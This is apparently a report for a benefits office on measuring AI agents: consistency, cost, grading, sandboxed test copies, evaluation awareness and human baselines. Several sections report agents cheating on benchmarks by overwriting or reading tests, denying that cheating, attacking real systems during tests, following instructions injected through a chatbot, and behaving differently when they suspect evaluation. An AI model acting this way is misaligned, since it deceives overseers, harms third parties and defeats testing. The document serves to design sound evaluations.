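Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If a case succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The matching estimate for pass@k is one minus C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged in the same way.

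In live service each case runs only once, and on a single run each agent gets about 20 of the 100 cases wrong. The difference between the agents still matters to the office, partly because claimants should be treated equally. The inconsistent agent can give two claimants with identical circumstances different amounts purely by chance, which is hard to defend on appeal.

The other reason is that the two agents need different remedies. If the steady agent's 20 failures share a recognisable feature, such as income from self-employment, the office can send those cases to officers and let the agent handle the rest without error. If they have nothing in common, the steadiness helps little. The wavering agent's failures can't be separated out in this way, but the office can run it three times on a copy of the record and act on the majority result. If the attempts are independent, this raises its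 accuracy to about 90%, or 94% with five attempts. The steady agent stays at 80% however often it runs. The agent with the lower pass^4 could therefore be the better one to build on, if the office can afford the extra runs.

### Consistency in published tests

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

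Later research studied consistency directly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team has paused updates with new models and is concentrating on measuring reliability, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard's page for that benchmark. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They ran each task five times and scored how consistent its outcome was as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

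The steady agent scores 1 on this measure and the wavering agent scores 0.36. An agent that fails every case would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. With only five runs, chance variation would also raise the wavering agent's score to about 0.49 on average.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and each benchmark had only one harness, so the office should not use the results to rank models. They are still good evidence that an accurate agent need not be consistent.

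Claimants create another kind of variation because they describe the same event in different words. Rabanser and colleagues measured its effect by having a language model reword each task five ways and dividing the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals. Most models performed well when the experimenters made tools fail at random, but they differed considerably in how much rewording lowered their accuracy.

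The most recent test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses questions that most people can answer. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants and test skills such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every group they answered correctly at least once. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants of a question. The weakest of the 12 models plotted in the paper scored 19% on this measure.

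These percentages will not carry over to a benefits agent. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the remaining errors came from visual perception. The prompts also involve no tools and no second turn. The design is still worth borrowing. The office could write the son's departure as a formal letter, a two-line message, a complaint about something else that mentions it in passing, and a note with spelling mistakes, and count how often the agent gets all four right.

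### Cost and time

If repeated attempts can raise accuracy, an accuracy score means little unless the tester also reports what the attempts cost. Kapoor and colleagues showed this in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They compared three complex published agents with a simple method. Whenever the model's program failed the example tests, this method called the same model again, up to five times, and made its output slightly more random each time. The best of the complex agents was not significantly more accurate than the simple method, and one of those agents cost more than 50 times as much. The simple method works because the example tests show which attempt to keep, so it benefits from a high pass@k.

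Newer models show similar trade-offs. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% but cost about five times as much. Spending more to have a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons.

Substitutes for the actual price can mislead. *AI Agents That Matter* describes a chart in which the developer Mistral compared models by active parameters, the part of a model that works on each piece of text. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama. The paper also separates the one-time cost of tuning an agent from the cost of each run. In an experiment on answering questions from Wikipedia, a search for shorter instructions and better examples cut the running cost of GPT-3.5 by 53% at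 similar accuracy, and the search paid for itself after about 1,350 questions. An office with thousands of cases a year would recover that kind of cost quickly.

Mehta recommends dividing the total cost by the number of successful tasks, so that failed attempts count. This measure is still too narrow for a benefits office, because every wrong case creates further work. The next example, again with invented figures, compares two agents on 1,000 cases where an officer's time to find and correct one error costs $60.

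| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Correct cases out of 1,000 | 880 | 940 |
| Running cost per correct case | $0.45 | $2.13 |
| Cost per case after corrections | $7.60 | $5.60 |

Agent X is almost five times cheaper than Agent Y before the office counts the cost of correcting errors. Agent Y is cheaper overall if correcting an error costs more than about $27. This calculation leaves out what the error costs the claimant.

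The office should also measure time from the claimant's message to the correct payment. The agent may finish its part in three minutes, but a case that it hands over may spend a week in a queue. The office should look at more than the average time, because run times can vary widely even on identical work. In the experiment by Akshathala and colleagues, one scenario took between 72 and 454 seconds over three runs. Mehta reports the share of tasks that an agent completes within a time limit, and two of the six agents exceeded a 30-second limit on 23% and 34% of software tasks.

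### Severity, procedure and groups of claimants

A success rate counts a misspelt street name and a wrongly stopped rent payment as one error each. To tell them apart, the office can assign a weight to each kind of error. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and apply the weights to violations of rules that the agent should never break:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

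If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older models, and severe violations were rare. A language model judged the violations, so the counts contain some error.

The weights are a value judgement. On this scale, one high-severity error counts as much as four low-severity ones, so an agent that puts a minor mistake into 40 of 1,000 letters and an agent that wrongly stops ten households' payments both score 0.99. An office that considers a stopped payment a hundred times worse than a minor mistake has to set its weights to match. When errors are measured in money, an overpayment of 50 and an underpayment of 50 cancel out in a net total, but one claimant now owes the office money and the other is short of rent, so the office should total overpayments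 and underpayments separately.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A test of ordinary size can easily miss the catastrophic ones. If the agent handles 300 test cases without wrongly stopping a payment, the true rate of wrongly stopped payments could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an office with 20,000 changes a year would wrongly stop payments to 200 households.

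An agent's score for following procedure also depends on what the tester counts. Mehta divides the number of violations by the number of actions to which a policy applies. Rabanser and colleagues count the share of tasks without any violation. If each benefits case has five such actions and the agent breaks a rule in 2% of them, it scores 98% by Mehta's method, but up to 10% of claimants have a violation in their case. The count per case is the better guide for an office that answers to individual claimants.

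A good overall score can also hide poor service for a minority. In this invented example, one claimant in five writes in a second language.

| Claimants | Share of cases | Officers correct | Agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in their first language | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Write in a second language | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 88.4% |

Overall, the agent stays within the office's two-point margin, and for most claimants it is slightly better than the officers. But for those who write in a second language, it makes almost twice as many errors as the officers do. To notice this, the office has to report results by group and include enough cases from each. The 74% is accurate to within about six percentage points with 200 second-language cases, but would be accurate only to within about 16 with 30.

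A gap like this may arise because the agent reads second-language messages badly or because these claimants have more complicated cases. The tester can separate the two causes by writing the same case in both styles and changing nothing else. If the agent's answer changes, the writing style caused the change.

The direction of errors also matters. Suppose the agent is 90% accurate for two groups, but most of its errors underpay people in one group and overpay people in the other. The harm would be very unequal even though the accuracy was the same. The office should therefore compare the rate of wrongful cuts between groups, as well as the rate of correct decisions.

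### When one combined score misleads

A manager may well want to combine the office's measurements into a single score. Mehta offers a weighted average of cost, speed, task success, compliance and reliability, with equal weights unless the organisation chooses others. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues propose a similar formula in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025). Their example gives technical performance a weight of 0.3, human factors 0.25, stability over time 0.2 and fit with the setting 0.25.

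In a weighted average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe an agent that scores 0.9 on technical performance but only 0.2 on human factors and stability. They say its combined score of 0.55 correctly indicates a problem. Yet with the same weights, an agent that scores 0.2 on technical performance and 0.9 on everything else gets 0.69. If the office chose by combined score, it would pick the second agent, which is pleasant, stable and well integrated but usually gets the payment wrong.

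How each number is scaled can also cause problems. Mehta rescales cost relative to the cheapest and most expensive agents in the comparison. If the cheapest gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0, an agent that costs $1.24 per task scores 0.80 among the six agents Mehta compares. Without the most expensive agent, the same agent would score 0.63. Mehta also divides accuracy by cost, which heavily favours cheap agents. The highest value among the six is 260, for an agent with 70% success at $0.27 per task. An agent that succeeded in only 35% of tasks at $0.10 each would score 350.

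Mehta supports the weighted average by reporting that it correlated at 0.83 with 15 experts' judgements of whether the agents were ready for use, compared with 0.41 for task success alone. This suggests that experts care about more than task success. Mehta did not measure how the agents performed in service, so the correlation isn't evidence that the weighted average predicts that performance.

A combined score is reasonable where the office would trade one quantity for another. For example, it might pay an extra ten cents per case to get an answer a day sooner. But no amount of speed makes up for failing to send a notice that the law requires. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The office can likewise set fixed limits on missed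 notices, wrongly stopped payments and gaps between groups, reject any agent that exceeds one of them, and weigh cost against speed only among the rest.

### Do technical measures crowd out the others?

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers and companies measure the wrong things. They reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025. 83% of the papers reported a technical measure such as task success or speed, 53% a measure of safety or governance, 30% a human-centred measure such as trust or usability, and 30% an economic one. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time. They conclude that industry's claims about productivity are premature.

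The 83% figure is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it looks, because a paper counted as technical if it reported any result on a task, any figure for speed or resource use, or any comparison between systems. Most evaluations can be expected to include at least one of these. Several of the measures in this section, including pass^k, would count as technical, so a paper could measure consistency thoroughly and still add to the supposed imbalance.

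The overall and subgroup figures in the review also cannot describe the same set of papers. The review gives the technical share as 96% among academic papers and 87% among industry publications, and the human-centred share as 34% and 57%. The overall shares, 83% and 30%, are each lower than both subgroup shares, which is impossible for an average of the two.

If the overall figures are right, the small overlap between technical and human-centred measures is more informative than the 83%. Half of the papers with a human-centred measure had no technical one. Researchers who study trust and those who study task success seem to be working on separate systems, and a reader can rarely learn whether the agent people trusted also got the answer right.

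The case studies are less convincing. In their review, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that systems with strong technical scores failed because nobody had measured human factors, stability or fit with the setting. But many of their examples are chatbots or older diagnostic tools, not agents, and several of the failures were errors in the task itself. A drive-through system added 260 chicken nuggets to an order, an airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about fares, and New York City's chatbot told businesses they could do illegal things. A whole-task test with a proper success criterion and realistic cases could have caught all three. The researchers also selected systems that failed, without checking whether systems with broader evaluations did better.

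Other examples do support the argument. Some diagnostic tools scored well in tests and then made little difference in hospitals, and clinicians had to spend time checking fluent summaries that contained false statements. Measuring only the software's success rate would have missed this checking time, and the benefits office would miss it too if it measured only the agent. If officers need eight minutes to check each of the agent's cases and ten minutes to decide a case themselves, even an agent that gets every case right would save them only two minutes per case.

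## Building the test: cases, environment and grading

A success criterion sets out how to mark one case. To measure the agent, the office also needs several hundred cases, a place where the agent can work on them without affecting real claims, and a way to mark the results.

### Drawing the cases

The best source of cases is the office's own archive, preferably a full year of it, because some kinds of change cluster in certain months. A random sample would reproduce the real mix of work but contain very few of the cases in which a mistake does the most damage. If 2% of changes end a claim, a sample of 400 would include about eight of them.

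The office can instead draw a separate random sample from each type of case and take extra cases from the rare and costly types. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The extra cases would distort the overall score, so the office has to weight each type's result by that type's share of the real work. In this invented example, the office tests 400 cases of three types.

| Type of change | Share of real work | Test cases | Agent correct | Share × accuracy |
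|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent or household | 88% | 200 | 188 (94%) | 82.7% |
| Self-employed income | 10% | 100 | 78 (78%) | 7.8% |
| End of a claim | 2% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 1.6% |
| All | 100% | 400 | 346 (86.5%) | 92.1% |

A plain count of correct cases gives 86.5%, below the 88% that the office's margin allows. Weighting each type of case by its share of the real work gives 92.1%, above the officers' 90%. The plain count is too low because the two difficult types make up half of the test but only 12% of the real work.

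Stratifying in this way widens the 95% margin of error around 92.1% to about 3.0 percentage points, from 2.6 for a random sample of the same size. But it lets the office estimate the agent's accuracy on ended claims to within about eight points, and the agent gets roughly one in five of them wrong. The office might well leave those claims to its officers, whatever the agent's overall accuracy.

Makers of public benchmarks choose their cases differently. El Filali and Bedar recommend making a new benchmark so hard that the leading models start with a score between 0.1% and 10%, which leaves room to measure progress. The office only needs to know how the agent would do in an ordinary week, so if the agent gets most of the cases right, that is good news rather than a fault in the test.

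The test cases can come from the archive, but the right answers can't, because the officers decided one case in ten wrongly. An agent that got every case right would match the archive only 90% of the time, and an agent that repeated the officers' mistakes would score higher. Experienced officers therefore have to decide the test cases afresh, using only the information and tools that the agent will have. They may find that some cases can't be solved this way, since last year's officer might have relied on a phone call that nobody wrote down. A test that included such cases would measure how well the agent guesses. El Filali and Bedar describe a similar fault, in which the task leaves out a file path that the grader later checks for.

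The people who write the agent's instructions should see only some of the test cases. Otherwise they may adjust the instructions until the agent passes those cases, and the score will be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

### Why no ready-made test will do

An office would not need to build its own test if a public benchmark already fitted its work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for such a benchmark in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, and derived six criteria from seven theories of public administration and automation. A benchmark should join its tasks into a process, use realistic tasks, cover work that public bodies do, and report overall performance, cost, and fairness between groups of people.

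The process criterion, the least familiar, requires each task to start from the agent's own earlier work, including any errors. Rystrøm and colleagues cite AutoPenBench, which tests whether an agent can break into a computer system through five connected stages. A benchmark of isolated tasks might instead give the agent 100 messages to classify, 100 payments to calculate and 100 letters to write, each with correct input, as in a component test.

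They also want the tasks to cover the whole process in realistic proportions. Public servants spend only a small part of their time deciding cases, and much of the rest on coordination and paperwork. Studies of earlier failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, the software with which Michigan wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A benefits test should therefore include cases in which the agent has to ask for a missing tenancy agreement or leave a note for the next officer.

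Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers (1,312 according to their methods section), using a language model to label them, and kept 640 benchmark papers. Of these, 518 tested agents, and 308 of those had realistic tasks. Of the 308, 94 also tested a process, and eight of those also concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

That final zero was almost certain whatever the other criteria were, because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness. The eight are more informative. They deal with judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, and none is close to the work of a benefits office.

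The labels also vary in quality. Rystrøm and colleagues checked them on a sample of 54 papers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.6. Agreement between the model and the human raters on the process criterion was only 0.29, and the model applied the label about three times as often as people did, so the true number is probably well below 94. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model's errors don't undermine their conclusion because people were generally stricter. That is true of the process and realism criteria, but the model was stricter on public-sector relevance and cost, and may have missed a few suitable benchmarks there.

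### A working copy of the office

The agent needs copies of everything it will use once deployed: the case database, the benefit calculator, the record editor and the mail system. For the claimant whose son moved out, the tester sets the clock to 10 March and loads the database as it stood that day. The copied mail system saves letters to a folder instead of sending them.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It rests on two requirements. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability the test is meant to measure, and the grader should pass a result if and only if the agent has completed the task. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second.

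Agents must not be able to read the answers or change the tests used for grading. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the tests with one that always passes. KernelBench, which tests programs written for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them.

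Agents do take such shortcuts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The benefits office test could also leak the answer, because last year's records contain the officer's decision. If the copy includes anything entered after 10 March, the agent can look up the new payment.

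The tester also has to restore the copy after every run. Otherwise, if the first run saves the correct payment of 620, the second run starts with that payment in place, and an agent that does nothing may pass. The runs would then not be independent, and any estimate of pass^k would be invalid.

Nothing in the copy should change during testing. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues found that this made the leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks 28 percentage points too low. In the benefits office, a new rent ceiling could likewise make last month's right answers wrong. If a tool becomes unavailable by accident, Zhu and colleagues advise stopping the evaluation so that the agent isn't marked down for it. The office can still test how the agent copes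 with an outage by staging one in some of the cases.

AI agents can do real harm during a test if the environment is connected to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and a few of them acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its evaluations.

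The same kind of configuration error in a benefits office could send hundreds of real claimants a letter about an invented cut. A benefits agent does much less dangerous work than the models in Anthropic's incidents, which were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Even so, the safest test copy has no working connection to the post or the live database, so nobody has to rely on instructions to stop the agent from using them.

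### How close to real conditions

Version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, recommends a test environment that mirrors live service as closely as possible, including its tools and outside connections. It tells organisations to weigh that realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. It also recommends varied test data, and repeated runs with small changes to the input, to bring out rare behaviour with serious effects. Testers should check whether the agent follows procedure, including any requirement to ask a person for approval, and how it responds to errors and unusual cases.

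The framework includes a trial with Google of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The trial began in August 2025 and lasted about four months, according to *AI Agents*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The agents tested government websites and the safety of chatbots, and helped citizens apply for social assistance.

The social assistance work is similar to that of the benefits office. The testers gave the agent some personal details that an application did not need, to see whether it would omit them, and it included them in a significant number of cases. The final form shows only that the agent failed, but the testers had also recorded its reasoning at each step. Sometimes the agent had judged the details relevant, and sometimes it had assumed that it should pass on everything it received. An engineer could correct that assumption by adding a sentence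 to the instructions, but correcting the agent's judgment might require examples of what counts as relevant.

Realistic material exposed other faults. For the chatbot tests, the team used prompts that people had written to get round chatbots' safety rules, in many formats, languages and lengths. The agent handled the formats and languages well but had trouble copying long replies, because it read them from screenshots. The testers also set up a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and in some runs the agent followed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. A claimant's message could carry instructions in the same way, so the office should include some in its test cases. IMDA's account of the trial can help the office choose what to test, but it gives no success rates and so can't be used to predict how often an agent will fail.

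Another of IMDA's case studies shows how to test limits on access. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, approached forbidden subjects through a series of indirect questions, and compared the replies with those that authorised accounts received. Without the comparison, a tester who doesn't know a figure may not notice that a vague reply has given it away. In the benefits office, a tester could use a junior officer's account to ask about a household that only senior staff may see.

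### Code as a grader

Most of the office's success criterion concerns facts in a database, such as the payment, its start date and the time of the letter. Code can check these quickly and gives the same result every time. But it applies the rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of several such mistakes.

| Benchmark | Fault in the grading | Effect |
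|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, an unchanged database counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | Share of correct programs overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2% |
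| CVE-Bench | A command in the log counts as a successful attack even if it never ran | Scores overstated by 32.5% |

The agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The 38% is the score that a useless agent could get. It does not mean that published scores on τ-bench are 38 points too high, because real agents try to do the tasks and may fail in ways that the grader catches. For CVE-Bench, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues did measure the effect on working agents, whose scores fell when the grading was corrected.

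The benefits office could easily make the τ-bench mistake with the cases that its agent should hand to an officer. If the grading code checks only that the claim is unchanged, and not that a question has reached the officer's queue, an agent that crashes on starting will pass all of these cases. A simple precaution is to run the whole test first with an agent that does nothing, since any case it passes has a faulty grader.

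Code can also reject good work. For example, an agent might put the appeal route on a second page of the notice, which the code does not check. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of error. It was a leading measure of programming agents, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people had checked by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found that agents passed the tests on 5.2% of the tasks without fixing the problem, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

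*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the shared code. A maintainer may turn down a change that works but is hard to read or duplicates something that already exists. The equivalent in the benefits office is whether a team leader would sign the decision and send the letter without changing either. This standard can catch faults that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a notice that contains every required item but leaves the claimant unsure what she will receive. However, somebody has to make that judgement hundreds of times.

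### Model judges and experts

Many testers use a language model as a judge because it can read large amounts of text quickly. El Filali and Bedar warn that the judge's biases and blind spots affect the results. Zhu and colleagues want evidence that a judge is accurate, is consistent and agrees with human graders before anyone relies on it.

To get that evidence, the office can have officers mark 200 of the letters without seeing the judge's marks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the officers find 160 good and 40 bad, and the judge passes 152 of the good letters and 12 of the bad ones. The judge agrees with the officers on 180 letters, or 90%. Alpha is about 0.68, which would usually count as acceptable even though the judge passed 30% of the bad letters.

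The two error rates show how the judge distorts a score. If *q* is the true share of good letters, then

share passed by the judge = 0.95*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.30 + 0.65*q*

An agent would score 88.5% if 90% of its letters were good, and 82% if 80% were. The judge therefore reduces a ten-point difference to 6.5 points, and a true shortfall of two points, the office's entire margin, would appear as 1.3. The office can correct a score by solving the equation for *q*, but it should treat the result as approximate, because the 30% is a rough estimate based on only 40 bad letters. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors whoever wrote the letter. A judge might be more lenient towards prose that resembles its own, so the office should check it separately on letters from the agent and letters from officers.

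UK AISI checked its cheating detector in a similar way. It revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Some cheating may still have gone undetected, so UK AISI treats its counts as minimums.

Experts are the usual standard for checking a judge, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In the benchmark review, researchers refined their definitions three times, yet their agreement on whether a paper measured fairness still reached an alpha of only 0.48. Officers can likewise disagree on whether a letter is clear enough, so the office should have two of them independently mark the same sample of letters. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably too vague for any judge to apply reliably.

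Most offices will need all three kinds of grader. IMDA suggests fixed checks for structured steps such as tool calls, and models or people for free text. In the benefits office, code can check the record and the mail log, a model can mark every letter for clarity, and officers can mark a random sample and every case that would end a claim. IMDA adds that somebody should look at each run as a whole, since graders that see only one step each may miss a pattern across several.

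### When the model recognises the test

Even with well-chosen cases, a faithful copy of the real environment and accurate graders, a test can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien writes that a model might exploit this by underperforming to hide its abilities or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is. The second is the greater worry for the benefits office, because an agent might check the household list every time in the test and skip the check once deployed.

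*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's ability to recognise a test and, separately, its tendency to think about tests unprompted. In a later round of UK AISI's sabotage tests, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use when asked, which the institute counts as an important limitation of its results.

In at least some settings, models now have a strong tendency to consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. One of its findings, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon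 wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A tester needs that estimate because recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same either way.

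Suppose the benefits agent suspects it is being tested in 96% of test cases and 5% of live ones. It skips the household check in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't.

skipped in the test: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 6% = 1.2%

skipped in service: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% ≈ 5.8%

The test understates the problem almost fivefold. Adding more cases would not correct this, because even ten thousand would still give an estimate of about 1.2%, only with a smaller margin of error.

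The 96% figure is unlikely to carry over to a benefits office. It comes from a single test of one model, and a routine message about rent gives a model much less evidence that it is being tested than a staged chance to misbehave does. This is another reason to use real cases and a realistic copy. UK AISI says it has responded with a tool that simulates realistic working environments for its tests. A shadow run is more realistic still because it uses live cases.

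The office can also test directly whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. It could run the same 200 cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a database named "test" and claimants called Jane Doe, and once without them. If the agent skips the household check more often in the second version, the ordinary test score is probably too favourable. If there is no difference, the office has learned less, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

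Reading the agent's reasoning is a less dependable safeguard now than it was during Singapore's trial. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without leaving a trace in the log.

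The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model that had attacked real people during UK AISI's cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the benefits agent stops a payment without notice in a test and writes in its log that the claimant isn't real, the office should still count the case as a failure, because the agent could make the same assumption about a real claimant.

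## Measuring the process people run now

A precise score for the agent is of limited use if the office knows only roughly how well its officers do the same work. The officers' 90% comes from audits, and it would have been different if the auditors had sampled other kinds of case or checked each decision only after a team leader had corrected it.

### Six measurements

Accuracy is one of six things the office should measure before it compares anyone with the agent. The results in this table are invented.

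| Measurement | How the office obtains it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Experienced officers decide a random sample of closed cases afresh | 10% wrong at the first decision |
| Working time | Officers log their time on each case, including phone calls | 13 minutes a case |
| Backlog | A weekly count of open cases | 800 cases |
| Consistency | Two officers decide the same 100 cases without conferring | Same result in 84 |
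| Later correction | Auditors follow the wrong decisions for a year | 40% put right |
| Cost | Officers' time at $60 an hour, including corrections | $15.40 a case |

The backlog determines how long claimants wait. About 80 changes arrive each working day. If officers close cases at the same rate, a backlog of 800 means a wait of ten working days for 13 minutes of work. An agent that halves the working time makes little difference to claimants unless the office uses the time saved to clear the queue.

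The cost is $13 for the 13 minutes plus an average of $2.40 for corrections, since the office later corrects 4% of all cases and each correction takes an hour.

Consistency is harder to interpret, because high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Two officers who are each right in 90% of cases would agree on all of them if they always made the same mistakes, but on only 80% if they never erred on the same case. Still, the two officers differed on 16 cases, so a claimant's payment can depend on who opens her message. Pass^k measures the same kind of variation in an agent, and an office that requires consistency from an agent should also know how consistent its staff are.

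### Four baselines

Suppose the agent gets 92% of cases right before anyone checks its work. Whether that is good enough depends on which human accuracy figure the office compares it with.

An expert baseline is the accuracy of a senior officer who can take as long as she likes over each case. An average-worker baseline is the accuracy of all the officers' first decisions. A process baseline measures what claimants finally receive, after team leaders' checks, complaints and appeals have corrected some of the errors. An improved-process baseline is what the office could achieve with an inexpensive change to its process. In this example, 30 of every 100 errors are wrong start dates, because officers enter the date of the message instead of the date of the change. A line of text beside the date field would prevent these errors at almost no cost and raise the accuracy of first decisions to 93%.

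The agent's cases would go through the same checks and appeals as the officers' cases, so the office should compare the final results for both. If checks and appeals correct 40% of the agent's errors, as they do with the officers', the agent's accuracy rises from 92% to 95.2%.

| Baseline | People correct | Agent correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with ample time | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
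| Average officer, first decision | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| Process with checks and appeals | 94% | 95.2% | +1.2 points |
| Process after the cheap improvement, with checks and appeals | 95.8% | 95.2% | −0.6 points |

Ignoring sampling error, the agent fails the office's two-point margin only when compared with the expert. But most of its advantage over the current process comes from avoiding an error that a line of text would also prevent. An office that measured only the average officer would credit the agent with a gain it could have mostly achieved simply by adding that line. The office might still buy the agent to save time, but it would need different figures to justify that.

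The 40% is a risky assumption because team leaders look for the mistakes they know officers tend to make. If they and the claimants caught only 10% of the agent's errors, its final accuracy would be 92.8%. That is 1.2 points below the current process and three points below the improved one, which is outside the margin.

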